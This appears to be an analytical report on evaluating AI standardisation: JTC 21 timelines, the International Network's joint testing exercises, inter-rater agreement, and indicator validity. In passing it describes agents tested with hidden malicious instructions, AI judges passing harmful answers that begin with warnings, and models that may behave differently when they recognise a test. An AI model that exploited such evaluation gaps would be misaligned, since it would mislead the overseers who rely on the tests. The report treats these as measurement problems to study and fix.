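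Survival analysis shows that it is too early to conclude much about the programme's typical speed. EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the first request to the reference in the Official Journal, and an average of finished work would rest on that standard alone. Nine of the ten topics on the list were still open at that point, so the median time could not yet be estimated.

### Where the time went

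Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the dates of the public enquiry for EN 18286, and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the distributor iTeh Standards, records when the formal vote ended.

| Period | End date | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first request to the opening of the enquiry | 30 October 2025 | 892 | 72% |
| Public enquiry | 22 January 2026 | 84 | 7% |
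| Handling of comments and formal vote | 11 June 2026 | 140 | 11% |
| From the vote to adoption | 12 July 2026 | 31 | 2% |
| From adoption to the reference | 14 October 2026 | 94 | 8% |

Nearly three quarters of the time had passed before the public could comment. Skipping the formal vote, the more controversial of the October measures, could have saved at most 140 of the 1,241 days, and probably fewer, because someone would still have had to read the comments. The small drafting group addressed the longer delay before public comment, so on this evidence it was the more promising measure for speed, although it also gave fewer people control over the text.

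Stage times can also support rough forecasts. EN 18286 took 255 days from the opening of its enquiry to adoption. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard, whose enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, would be ready on about 17 January 2027. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January as the planned publication date. The plan looks realistic, though this comparison relies on only one earlier standard. On that schedule, the standard will miss the target of late 2026 and appear less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

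### Deadlock, careful work or too few people

A long drafting stage may mean that members cannot agree, that they are working carefully, or that too few of them are doing the work. Elapsed time alone cannot distinguish these causes, so the evaluator has to look at successive drafts and how comments were handled. In a deadlock, the same objections return and the disputed clauses hardly change. Careful work produces settled objections, trial runs, and revisions that respond to them. An under-staffed group has sections without an editor and undisputed comments that remain unanswered. Adding editors would speed up an under-staffed group but do little to resolve a deadlock.

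Commission officials largely blamed JTC 21's delays on a shortage of technical expertise. The committee's secretariat, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), emphasised the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. These accounts are compatible. About 200 people registered for the committee's Copenhagen meeting in November 2025, but a committee of that size can still be short of people who know both how AI systems fail and how to write requirements an auditor can check.

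The December 2025 edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* suggests that the cause of delay varied between drafts. The risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text, which points to disagreement. ETUC reported in February 2026 that this group had finished its draft in December, so the disagreement did not become a permanent deadlock. The datasets group needed more contributions, which points to a lack of people. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft because the Commission had found that it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so that delay was needed to produce a usable text. An average delay for the whole committee would not have shown these differences.

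### Commercial conflict and delay

In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) tested whether commercial conflict slows committees down by studying the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its output slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet turned from an academic network into a business. Simcoe measured how long proposals took to get from first draft to final document. He measured commercial conflict by the share of messages on each working group's mailing list that came from commercial addresses.

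Commercial groups might have been slower because their subjects were harder, so Simcoe compared two types of document from the same organisation. Some were intended as standards, which could give one company's technology an advantage over another's. The others only provided information or described experiments. Greater commercial participation was associated with longer delays for the standards, relative to the other documents. Technical difficulty alone should have slowed both types similarly. Simcoe concluded that conflict over who would gain from the standards explained a significant part of the slowdown.

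The finding is relevant to AI, but an evaluator should apply the method to AI standards before assuming the conclusion holds for them. JTC 21 published two technical reports in 2024 and another in 2025, well before its first harmonised standard. Simcoe's account would predict this, because a report does not determine who may sell what. But reports are also shorter and easier to write, and three are too few to prove much. A proper test would compare the time many drafts took to reach agreement with the share of comments on each that came from commercial participants. Only the committee could carry out this test at present, because outsiders cannot see whom the experts on JTC 21 represent.

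### Committees and markets

A slow committee may still be better than leaving the choice of standard to the market. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, modelled two firms that each prefer their own technology but would rather share the other's than be incompatible. In the market version, each firm can commit to its own technology or wait. If one commits, the other follows, and they have a common standard. If both commit at the same moment, they end up with incompatible technologies. In the committee version, they negotiate before committing, and each holds out, hoping the other will give in.

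Suppose that in the market each firm has a 30 percent chance of committing in any month in which neither has yet done so. (In the actual model, the firms choose these chances strategically.) The chance that exactly one commits in a given month is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 percent, and the chance that both do is 9 percent. In the remaining 49 percent of cases, they face the same choice next month. The process ends within about two months on average, but the chance that it ends in two incompatible standards is 9 / (9 + 42), or about 18 percent.

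Negotiation takes longer because a firm that holds out loses only time, but it avoids many of these clashes. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee was slower but more likely to achieve coordination, and that it performed better in their model even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can still commit on their own, performed better still.

Evaluators should not compare a committee's speed with that of one company writing its own rules. A developer can publish a cyber test in a month, but if four developers each publish their own, regulators still have no common result. In the model, firms gain directly from compatibility, as makers of plugs and sockets do, but an AI developer may gain little from using the same safety test as its rivals. The model also leaves out the people who may be harmed while the firms negotiate.

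### Moved deadlines and reduced scope

The slippage an evaluator measures depends on which plan they compare against, and plans change. The records for EN 18286 contain at least four due dates. The secretariat's slides give August 2026 as the new deadline, a year later than the date in the Commission's decision. The distributor's record gives a due date for the formal vote.

| Plan | Due | What happened | Result |
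|---|---|---|---|
| First request, 2023 | April 2025 | Adopted on 12 July 2026 | More than 14 months late |
| Second request, June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | Adopted on 12 July 2026 | More than 10 months late |
| Secretariat's slides, September 2025 | August 2026 | Adopted on 12 July 2026 | On time |
| Stage record for the formal vote | 2 December 2026 | Vote closed on 11 June 2026 | Almost 6 months early |

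All four results are correct, so a committee that wanted to look good could choose the last and a critic could choose the first. Similarly, whether the standard arrived in time for the companies that need it depends on whether it is judged against the start date before or after the 2026 postponement. The reference appeared 73 days after the high-risk duties were originally due to start, but almost 14 months before the new start date.

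A work item can keep its name while its scope shrinks. In December 2025, the plan was for prEN 18229-1 to enter public enquiry on 23 January 2026, with logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. An earlier sheet from Portail Qualité also shows a second part on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the standard had three parts, and the first covered only logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) confirms that a public draft of that part exists. A report that marked "prEN 18229-1 published for comment" as complete would be accurate, but it would not show that two of the three topics had moved elsewhere. Accuracy and robustness no longer appear in the title of any part. That work may continue under other items, since the sheet lists only major projects, but an evaluator should ask where it went.

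The group also changed the risk management standard to finish it sooner. It set aside earlier contributions on a catalogue of risks and planned a separate project for them, and the draft went to the Commission with a revised scope. According to *AI Risk Management*, from the German standards body DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Under the October measures, if a standard skips its formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version. This gets the standard out earlier but leaves some of the work undone, so the number of comments carried over should be reported with the publication date.

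Evaluators can show changes to both schedule and scope by recording the original plan when work begins and leaving that entry unedited. For each work item, the record should list the topics, a short statement of scope, the start date and the planned date for each stage. Later plans go beside the original, with the reason for each change. The progress report can then show delays against both the original and latest plans, and how many of the original topics are covered. This does not penalise a committee for sensible changes. For example, splitting prEN 18229 may have been wise if logging was ready and human oversight was not.

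The record also has to specify which country's dates it uses. Work on the risk management standard began on 9 April 2024. Finland's comment period on the draft ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, as SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026) shows, whereas Germany's opened only on 11 September, according to DIN (2026). An evaluator who used Finland's opening date for one standard and Germany's for the next would record a four-month delay that never happened.

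### Does AI move too fast for standards?

Critics argue that AI changes faster than committees can write standards, so a standard will be out of date when it appears. The European record partly supports them. The Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026, and developers of those models have to rely on the code of practice instead. Delay can also have lasting effects. Under the 2026 regulation, a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The extra 16 months for recruitment, education and similar uses therefore exempt some systems for much longer than that.

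The argument is weaker for some kinds of text. Suppose a set of cyberattack tasks can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones for 18 months after experts choose it. If a committee takes 24 months to publish the set, it will no longer work when it comes out. A rule about who can stop a release may stay useful for ten years, so it would be reasonable to spend two years drafting it. (These figures are invented.) EN 18286 is closer to such a rule, because it covers how a provider organises its work and does not depend on a particular generation of models.

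A standard can also be published too soon. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gains the presumption of conformity only if it passes the Commission's review, however early it is published. If the cybersecurity group had published the draft that the Commission criticised, it would have improved its slippage figure but left companies without the legal certainty they wanted. A committee can reduce the conflict between speed and care by putting lasting requirements in the main text and test tasks in an annex that it updates separately. An evaluator would then time the main text and the annex separately, and would compare the interval between annex updates with the time it takes for new models to make the tasks outdated.

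## Joint safety testing and agreement between testers

Joint testing is meant to produce a method that works for different testers, and the most direct evidence that it does is that they get the same answer when they apply it to the same AI system. An evaluator can measure this agreement from the test results. Approval of a written standard shows only that members accept the same text. A standards committee can update an annex of test tasks on schedule without knowing whether two laboratories that use it would get the same score. In the invented cyber group, for example, all eight organisations might approve the protocol while its two government institutes reach opposite verdicts on one model.

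### The International Network

Governments are developing such methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes and offices that work on AI testing. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Ten countries and the EU announced plans for the Network in Seoul in May 2024, according to an Atlantic Council commentary. The Network started that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

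The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name and mandate, with the UK as coordinator. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the emphasis is now on rigorous, comparable ways to assess what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. A better method for measuring a model's ability in mathematics would therefore count as progress under the new mandate, although it might do little for safety.

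### Three joint testing exercises

Members have published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes tested the same AI models to compare and align their methods. The institutes were more interested in why results differed than in how well the models performed.

| Exercise | AI models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and a multilingual test in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
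| Second, up to February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, covering five kinds of harm | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each |
| Third, July 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| Third, July 2025: cyber security | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks | UK, EU and Australia |

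The pilot produced the clearest example of testers removing a disagreement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore's first score on the mathematics test was 89.9 percent, compared with 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams compared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much text the model could produce. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, which reduced the range from 6.5 points to 1.6. The smaller range is stronger evidence of progress than the weekly meetings that led to it.

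The disagreement on the reading test was of a different kind. The US scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The US team had spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave it basic instructions. Debugging could not close this gap, because the US team was measuring something closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the others something closer to what it does when asked simply.

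In the second exercise, an AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators from the institutes then rated the same responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rate in Japanese (18.9 percent). Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

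The human reviewers also disagreed with each other. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright protection. The answers in English and French were similar, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. In Korea, four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the tests on fraud and data leaks, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Some disagreements were about the request, such as an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts, which the judges classed as harmless.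 Others arose when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, because some judges passed the agent where humans failed it.

These rates are higher than in the second exercise, but the tasks, models, judges and annotation process had all changed, so the increase does not show that the institutes' methods got worse. Annotators in the second exercise could see the judge's verdict, which may have influenced some of them, while the third exercise kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. The discrepancy rate also leaves out cases that the annotators marked "not applicable", which are often the hardest to assess. To measure progress between exercises, the Network would need a fixed, private set of responses for its members to rate each time.

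### Agreement beyond chance

Two testers who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time, even if neither can recognise a dangerous response. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the testers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two institutes rate the same 100 responses:

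| | Institute B: safe | Institute B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Institute A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 responses, but each institute calls 90 percent of responses safe. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "safe" in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of cases and both would say "unsafe" in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. They would therefore agree 82 percent of the time by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This means the institutes achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table also shows that they agreed on only five of the 15 responses that at least one of them called unsafe.

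The two assessors agreed on 65 percent of verdicts under the invented Standard A, with a kappa of about 0.04, and on 94 percent under the invented Standard B, with a kappa of about 0.87.

Results from the second joint exercise show how much the correction matters. Japan's institute published full counts for 400 prompts translated from a safety benchmark developed by MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium. The kappa values below are calculated from those counts.

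| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and humans: acceptable | 319 | 370 |
| Judge and humans: unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Only humans: unacceptable | 40 | 19 |
| Only judge: unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The judge's raw agreement with humans was higher on Model 2 than on Model 1, but its kappa was lower. The judge missed 40 of the 81 responses from Model 1 that humans found unacceptable (49 percent) and 19 of the 30 from Model 2 (63 percent). Its raw agreement was higher on Model 2 mainly because that model gave fewer unacceptable answers.

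Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of safe and unsafe responses. If the two institutes in the first example had both called 45 responses safe and 45 unsafe, and again split evenly on the other ten, raw agreement would still be 90 percent but kappa would be 0.80. A network could therefore raise its kappa by choosing a more even mix of responses. If it publishes the four counts beside kappa, readers can see how even the mix was.

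### Repeatability and reproducibility

A tester needs to know how much its own results vary before it blames another institute for a different result. Repeatability is how closely one institute's results match when it repeats a test with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely the results match when another institute runs the test with its own staff and equipment.

Suppose one government institute in the cyber group runs the protocol five times on a model and gets scores of 79, 80, 81, 82 and 83 percent. The other gets 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. Both have good repeatability, but their averages are nine points apart, so reproducibility is poor and more runs will not close the gap. The institutes have to look for a difference in set-up, as the three institutes did in the pilot. The UK and US teams gave margins of only about half a point for their mathematics scores, far too small to explain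 the gap with Singapore. If the two cyber institutes' scores had each ranged from 60 to 90 instead, it would be almost impossible to tell from one run each whether their methods differed.

AI agents make test results harder to repeat. In the third exercise's cyber tests, each agent tried every task ten times. On one set of 79 tasks, Model E had mixed results on 39, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model F had mixed results on 45. On about half the tasks or more, two institutes with identical set-ups could therefore easily get opposite results if each ran only one attempt. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

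The scoring rule matters as much as the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task on 20 percent of attempts, an institute that tries once will usually record a failure. An institute that allows ten attempts and requires only one success will record a pass 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The two can therefore report different results even if both ran the test correctly.

The cyber team also varied the instructions, the tools and the amount of text each agent could use, and none of these made much difference. But raising the temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is, made one model perform worse. The detailed analysis says this was Model E, while the summary of findings says it was Model F. Someone who tried to reproduce the work from the summary might adjust the wrong model.

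Most of the multilingual results reveal little about reproducibility, because Singapore ran the models for every language and the other institutes mainly rated the responses. Australia and Japan each repeated a language with slightly different computing arrangements, which did test reproducibility, but on a small scale. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified each member's role in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models as well. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, although Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third. The records do not show whether the two chose these roles. Nobody yet knows whether Kenya and Canada would get the same results as Singapore, so counting ten members as ten independent testers would exaggerate what the Network has shown.

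### What the members have agreed since

In San Diego, members turned some of these lessons into eight points of agreement, which the UK institute published in February 2026. The right-hand column lists ways an outsider could check whether a tester follows each point.

| Agreed point | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before testing | A dated statement of purpose |
| Make methods transparent and repeatable | Another institute reruns the test from the report |
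| Match the test conditions to its purpose | The report gives the settings and the reasons for them |
| Build in quality assurance | Someone has read a sample of transcripts |
| Report each evaluation separately | Methods and results listed for each test |
| Make the main findings easy to understand | A policymaker can explain them correctly |
| Strengthen validity | Margins of error and realistic test conditions |
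| Consider different languages and cultures | Separate results for each language |

Members had not settled whether evaluations should rest on a risk model, which is a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They were also undecided on what to prioritise with limited resources, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

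This is weaker than consensus in ISO, where members vote on a text and can appeal. It is also hard to know how much of the agreement the Network caused. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the meeting. CAISI (2026) described the result as a "preliminary consensus" that reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft practices for benchmark evaluations. Some members might have adopted similar principles from that draft without a meeting.

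The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes had also written posts about the open questions. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform and using light tests first. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive details such as datasets on chemical weapons. Singapore's explains how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists a fourth contributor to the series, the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. Each post is an output of the body that wrote it and becomes an output of the Network only if the other members adopt its answer.

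*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It advises them to run several trials of each test item, check AI judges against human ratings on a representative sample, and consider calculating the agreement between several judges. It also recommends using separate test items for adjusting a test and for producing the final score.

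The first guidance deliberately covers only existing tests that software scores automatically. It excludes building new tests, interpreting results, attacks on a model's safeguards, and most of the special problems of testing agents. The third joint exercise was about agents, so its lessons concern a subject that the guidance mostly omits and that members plan to work on next. The guidance is also not very specific in places. For example, it leaves the number of trials to the tester's budget, so two assessors could disagree about whether three were enough.

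Repeating a joint exercise with institutes that follow the guidance could show whether it works, if their level of agreement were compared with that in earlier exercises. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise later than the one from July 2025.

### When all the testers share a flawed test

Testers can agree more closely without the test getting better. If two institutes use the same AI judge, and it accepts any response that begins with a warning, they will agree perfectly that harmful responses beginning this way are safe. Kappa cannot reveal the error because it measures only the testers' agreement with each other.

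Aligning methods can lead testers to agree on an underestimate of a model's abilities. In the pilot's reading test, all three institutes could have agreed in advance to use the UK's basic instructions. Their scores would probably have been close to 73, and they would not have discovered that the model could reach 82.7. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same kind of agreement would lead testers to underestimate those abilities.

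In the third exercise, agents were sometimes harder to trick with hidden malicious instructions in Farsi than in English, which looks like better safety. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results suspected that the agents were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. If the team was right, two institutes could get exactly the same good score and both wrongly conclude that the agents were safer in Farsi.

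The Network's guidance warns of other flaws: a model may have seen the questions in training, may find the answers online or in files left in the test environment, or may behave differently when it recognises a test. All of these would affect every institute that used the same material.

To detect a shared flaw, testers need evidence from outside the test. One method is to plant cases with known answers. Suppose experts confirm that 20 of 100 responses are harmful, and two institutes both flag the same eight of those 20 and pass the other 92 responses. Their kappa is 1, but they have found only 40 percent of the harmful responses. Another method is to write new questions of the same difficulty and keep them private. If a model scores 90 percent on the published questions and 60 percent on the new ones, it has probably learned the published set. An institute could also build a second test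 of the same ability without seeing the first. In the cyber group, the security firm could set up a realistic company network and see whether models that failed the protocol's tasks could still break in. Reading transcripts also helps, because an answer copied from a leftover file gets the same score as a real solution.

### From joint tests to formal standards

A flawed test does more damage once a formal standard refers to it, so it is worth closely tracking how joint tests reach standards bodies. MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate, is partway through that process. The consortium's working group on AI risk and reliability develops such benchmarks jointly with its members, and 400 of the prompts in the Network's second exercise came from AILuminate.

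MLCommons also takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. It reports that two standards that recently reached the publication stage cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing: ISO/IEC 42119-2, on testing AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42119-3, on checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose. It is also contributing to ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and the assessment of generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42003, which will explain how to apply the management standard ISO/IEC 42001.

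Being cited as an example is useful recognition, but it does not oblige anyone to run the benchmark, and MLCommons has an interest in presenting the citation favourably. The consortium repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room", and it is taking part as the committee decides what makes a good benchmark. Its experience is a good reason to include it, and also a reason to check whether the criteria in 42119-8 would suit benchmarks built in other ways.

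In a 2024 piece for the Atlantic Council, Courtney Lang urged government institutes to take their testing methods to SC 42, both to spread the methods and to learn from the committee. NIST already does something similar by offering its zero drafts to private standards bodies. The Network's guidance for its ten members also builds on a NIST document, the draft practices for benchmark evaluations.

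Testing methods can also gain force without going through a standards body. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires developers to show that their model evaluations are reproducible. The AI Office supervises those developers and belongs to the Network. It was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests in the third exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), so it has direct experience of how hard reproducibility is to achieve.

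The table classifies the main steps along these routes.

| Step | Type of evidence |
|---|---|
| Institutes compare code and logs | Process |
| Institutes align their set-ups and get closer scores | Output: a shared method, with evidence that it works |
| The Network publishes guidance | Output |
| A testing company changes its methods to follow the guidance | Outcome |
| The UK, EU and Australia use the US institute's version of a hacking test | Outcome for the US institute, input to the joint exercise |
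| MLCommons publishes a safety benchmark | Output for MLCommons |
| MLCommons' experts help to draft ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Process |
| Two ISO/IEC standards cite MLCommons' benchmarks | Output for the committee, outcome for MLCommons |
| A developer holds back a model because of a test result | Outcome |

Three other members ran their hacking tests with software from the United States, which did not take part in the third exercise. A count of participants would miss this contribution. Yet this kind of adoption is better evidence of a useful method than participation, because the institutes had to trust the code enough to base their own results on it.

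## Whether early indicators predict later results

Three institutes adopted American software for their hacking tests, but nobody has shown that the results made any AI system safer. To treat such evidence as progress towards safety, an evaluator has to accept up to three premises:

- Good process yields better agreements.
- Organisations adopt better agreements.
- Adoption reduces harm.

A process indicator, such as the share of members who comment on a draft, predicts reduced harm only if all three premises hold. An output indicator, such as coverage, relies on the last two. The number of developers that run an agreed test relies only on the premise that adoption reduces harm.

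Predictive validity is how well an indicator's current value forecasts the later result it is meant to stand for. Researchers often express it as a correlation, which is 1 if the two move together perfectly and 0 if the indicator does not improve a linear forecast.

### How the forecast weakens

Suppose researchers measure process, agreements, adoption and impact in many standards projects, and express each as a distance from the average in standard deviations. In a simple linear model, each stage depends partly on the one before it and partly on unrelated factors, or "noise":

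- agreement = 0.5 × process + noise
- adoption = 0.5 × agreement + noise
- impact = 0.5 × adoption + noise

Each link then has a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong for research on organisations. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives impact = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × process + noise, so the correlation between process and impact is only 0.125.

| Indicator | Correlation with impact | Variation in impact explained | Chance that an above-average project has above-average impact |
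|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.125 | 1.6% | 54% |
| Agreement | 0.25 | 6.3% | 58% |
| Adoption | 0.5 | 25% | 67% |

The last column assumes that all the measures are normally distributed. A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time, so knowing that a project has good process barely improves the forecast. For process and impact to have a correlation of 0.5, each link would need a correlation of about 0.79.

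A correlation as weak as 0.125 is also hard to detect. A researcher would need about 500 projects for an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual 5 percent significance level, compared with about 29 for a correlation of 0.5. JTC 21's whole catalogue in July 2026 had 53 documents, including those still in development, so testing each link separately is more practical.

The multiplication assumes that each stage affects impact only through the next one. If trust within the cyber group leads one developer to warn the others about an attack, the process reduces harm without any agreement, and the true correlation is higher than 0.125. A common cause can also raise the correlation. For example, cautious companies may both hold open meetings and release their models carefully. Openness would then predict fewer harms, but making a reckless company open its meetings would not make it careful.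 A funder can therefore use the indicator to choose between groups as long as it predicts results, but to justify paying groups to improve their score, the funder needs evidence that the improvement itself causes better results.

### Participation in environmental decisions

Environmental policy offers the largest set of cases for testing whether good process leads to better agreements. Researchers in Germany and elsewhere collected published case studies of public decisions in Western democracies and scored each case on who took part, how intensively people communicated, and how much influence the authority gave participants. They then compared these scores with the strength of the environmental provisions in the resulting plan, agreement or permit.

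Participation might improve those provisions, but it might also weaken them, for instance by giving polluters more opportunities to object. In *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance*, Newig, Challies and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and sort the ways participation could affect the environment into five clusters.

An indicator and a result can be correlated because they share a cause. In an early analysis, *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) found high correlations between several features of participation and strong environmental provisions. Most of these correlations largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for what the public authority wanted from the start. Authorities that favoured strong protection also tended to run more participatory processes. Giving participants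 real influence still had a significant effect, as did more sophisticated forms of communication such as deliberation.

Jager, Newig and colleagues (2021) reported in a corrigendum to a related article that they had entered two cases in the database twice, so the 307 cases were really 305. Correcting this shifted the effects in that article's main model by no more than 0.04 and did not change its conclusions.

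The team's analysis of the 305 cases, published in 2023, produced results more favourable to participation. Communication, influence and representation all affected the strength of the provisions, even after the researchers controlled for the authority's goals. Influence was the most stable predictor. Intensive communication predicted stronger provisions on conservation but not on environmental health.

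The results changed between the 2019 and 2023 analyses, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the size of any one effect. But both analyses support the importance of influence, which suggests that evaluators of AI standards should give more weight to accepted changes than to membership or attendance. In the 2019 analysis, conservation provisions were also weaker when groups that wanted to exploit the resource were represented, while the presence of citizens or civil society made no significant difference. The effective number of interest categories would not show this difference.

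### Groundwater plans

A study of groundwater in California measured the content of agreements more directly. State law requires local agencies to write plans that set minimum groundwater levels. In *Stakeholder integration predicts better outcomes from groundwater sustainability policy*, Perrone, Rohde and colleagues (2023) scored 108 of these plans from 0 to 8 on how well each took account of farms, households and ecosystems, then compared the minimum levels with the depths of wells and plant roots. They counted a well as protected if a monitoring well stood within about 2.4 kilometres and the groundwater there could fall to the plan's minimum without leaving the first well dry.

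| Group | Protected in plans with low integration | Protected in plans with high integration | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household wells | 26% | 47% | Yes |
| Ecosystems | 6% | 19% | Yes |
| Farm wells | 41% | 48% | No |

This is stronger evidence than a survey, because well depths don't depend on people's opinions of the meetings. The results also suggest that being included helps most when a group has no other way to influence the plans. Irrigation districts, which mainly serve farms, can become the agencies that write the plans, so farmers may have influence even where the text hardly mentions them. Households and ecosystems don't have that option. In AI standards work, participation may likewise help consumer groups and others who lack a vote or a large staff the most.

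The study is weaker as a test of process. The researchers based the integration score on the finished plan, including its commitments to each group, so the score partly measures the agreement itself. Although the title uses the word "outcomes", the protection figures describe what would happen if water fell to the permitted minimum levels, which are outputs in the results chain. More than half of household wells lacked protection even in the plans that scored highest.

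### Hydropower licences

Ulibarri (2015), in *Collaboration in Federal Hydropower Licensing*, examined later effects of cooperation. US utilities need a federal licence to run a dam and must renew it every 30 to 50 years. Two of the renewal procedures encourage utilities to prepare their applications with government agencies, tribes and non-governmental organisations. Ulibarri studied all 24 licences renewed under these procedures between 2007 and 2012. The rules and types of participant were similar across cases, but the quality of cooperation varied, so the comparison is fairer than one between unrelated projects.

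The survey was answered by 275 participants, a response rate of 19 to 24 percent, and the analysis used 270 of them. Participants answered 20 questions based on the framework of engagement, motivation and capacity, then rated four kinds of result. The table shows how much higher participants tended to rate each result for every extra point they gave cooperation, on seven-point scales.

| Result | Increase per point of cooperation |
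|---|---|
| Effects on the process and participants, such as learning and better relationships | 0.94 |
| Quality of the licence | 0.78 |
| Predicted effects on the environment | 0.65 |
| Predicted effects on power production and the local economy | 0.28 |

All four relationships were statistically significant, and they weakened with distance from the meetings, as expected under the linear model. The figures are slopes, not correlations, so they cannot be multiplied in the same way. Ulibarri attributes the weakening to more outside factors intervening at each step. For example, the regulator may alter the licence, and the weather affects the river however well people cooperated. The economic figure may also be low because protecting a river often means generating less power.

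The main weakness of Ulibarri's study is that the same people rated both the process and the results, and no one measured the condition of the rivers. A path analysis of four UNESCO biosphere reserves, *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders?*, found that people who joined more activities rated the process more highly and, in turn, the outcomes. Some of the relationships Ulibarri found could therefore reflect general goodwill. But goodwill alone would probably have raised all four ratings by similar amounts, so the participants seem to have distinguished between them. Ulibarri also examined the licences themselves in a companion study. According to a Stanford University summary, more collaborative processes produced licences that were better for the environment and easier to implement.

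Different parts of cooperation predicted different results. Engagement, which includes solving problems together and looking for solutions that meet common needs, predicted all four results. Trust and shared commitment predicted only the effects on the process and participants. Capacity, which includes scientific knowledge and leadership, predicted the quality of the licence and, less consistently, the environmental effects. If the same holds for the cyber group, a survey of trust would mainly indicate whether members would work together again. The share of objections that receive a reasoned answer and the number of members who understand cyber security would better predict the quality of the protocol.

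### Studying only the groups that succeeded

Collective impact projects, the cross-sector efforts for which FSG wrote its list of indicators, usually have a central "backbone" organisation to coordinate them. In *When Collective Impact Has an Impact*, Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues (2018) studied 25 of these projects in the United States and Canada. The projects addressed problems ranging from homelessness to river pollution. Some had recorded changes in the people or places they served, so the researchers could examine the whole chain, which the environmental studies could not.

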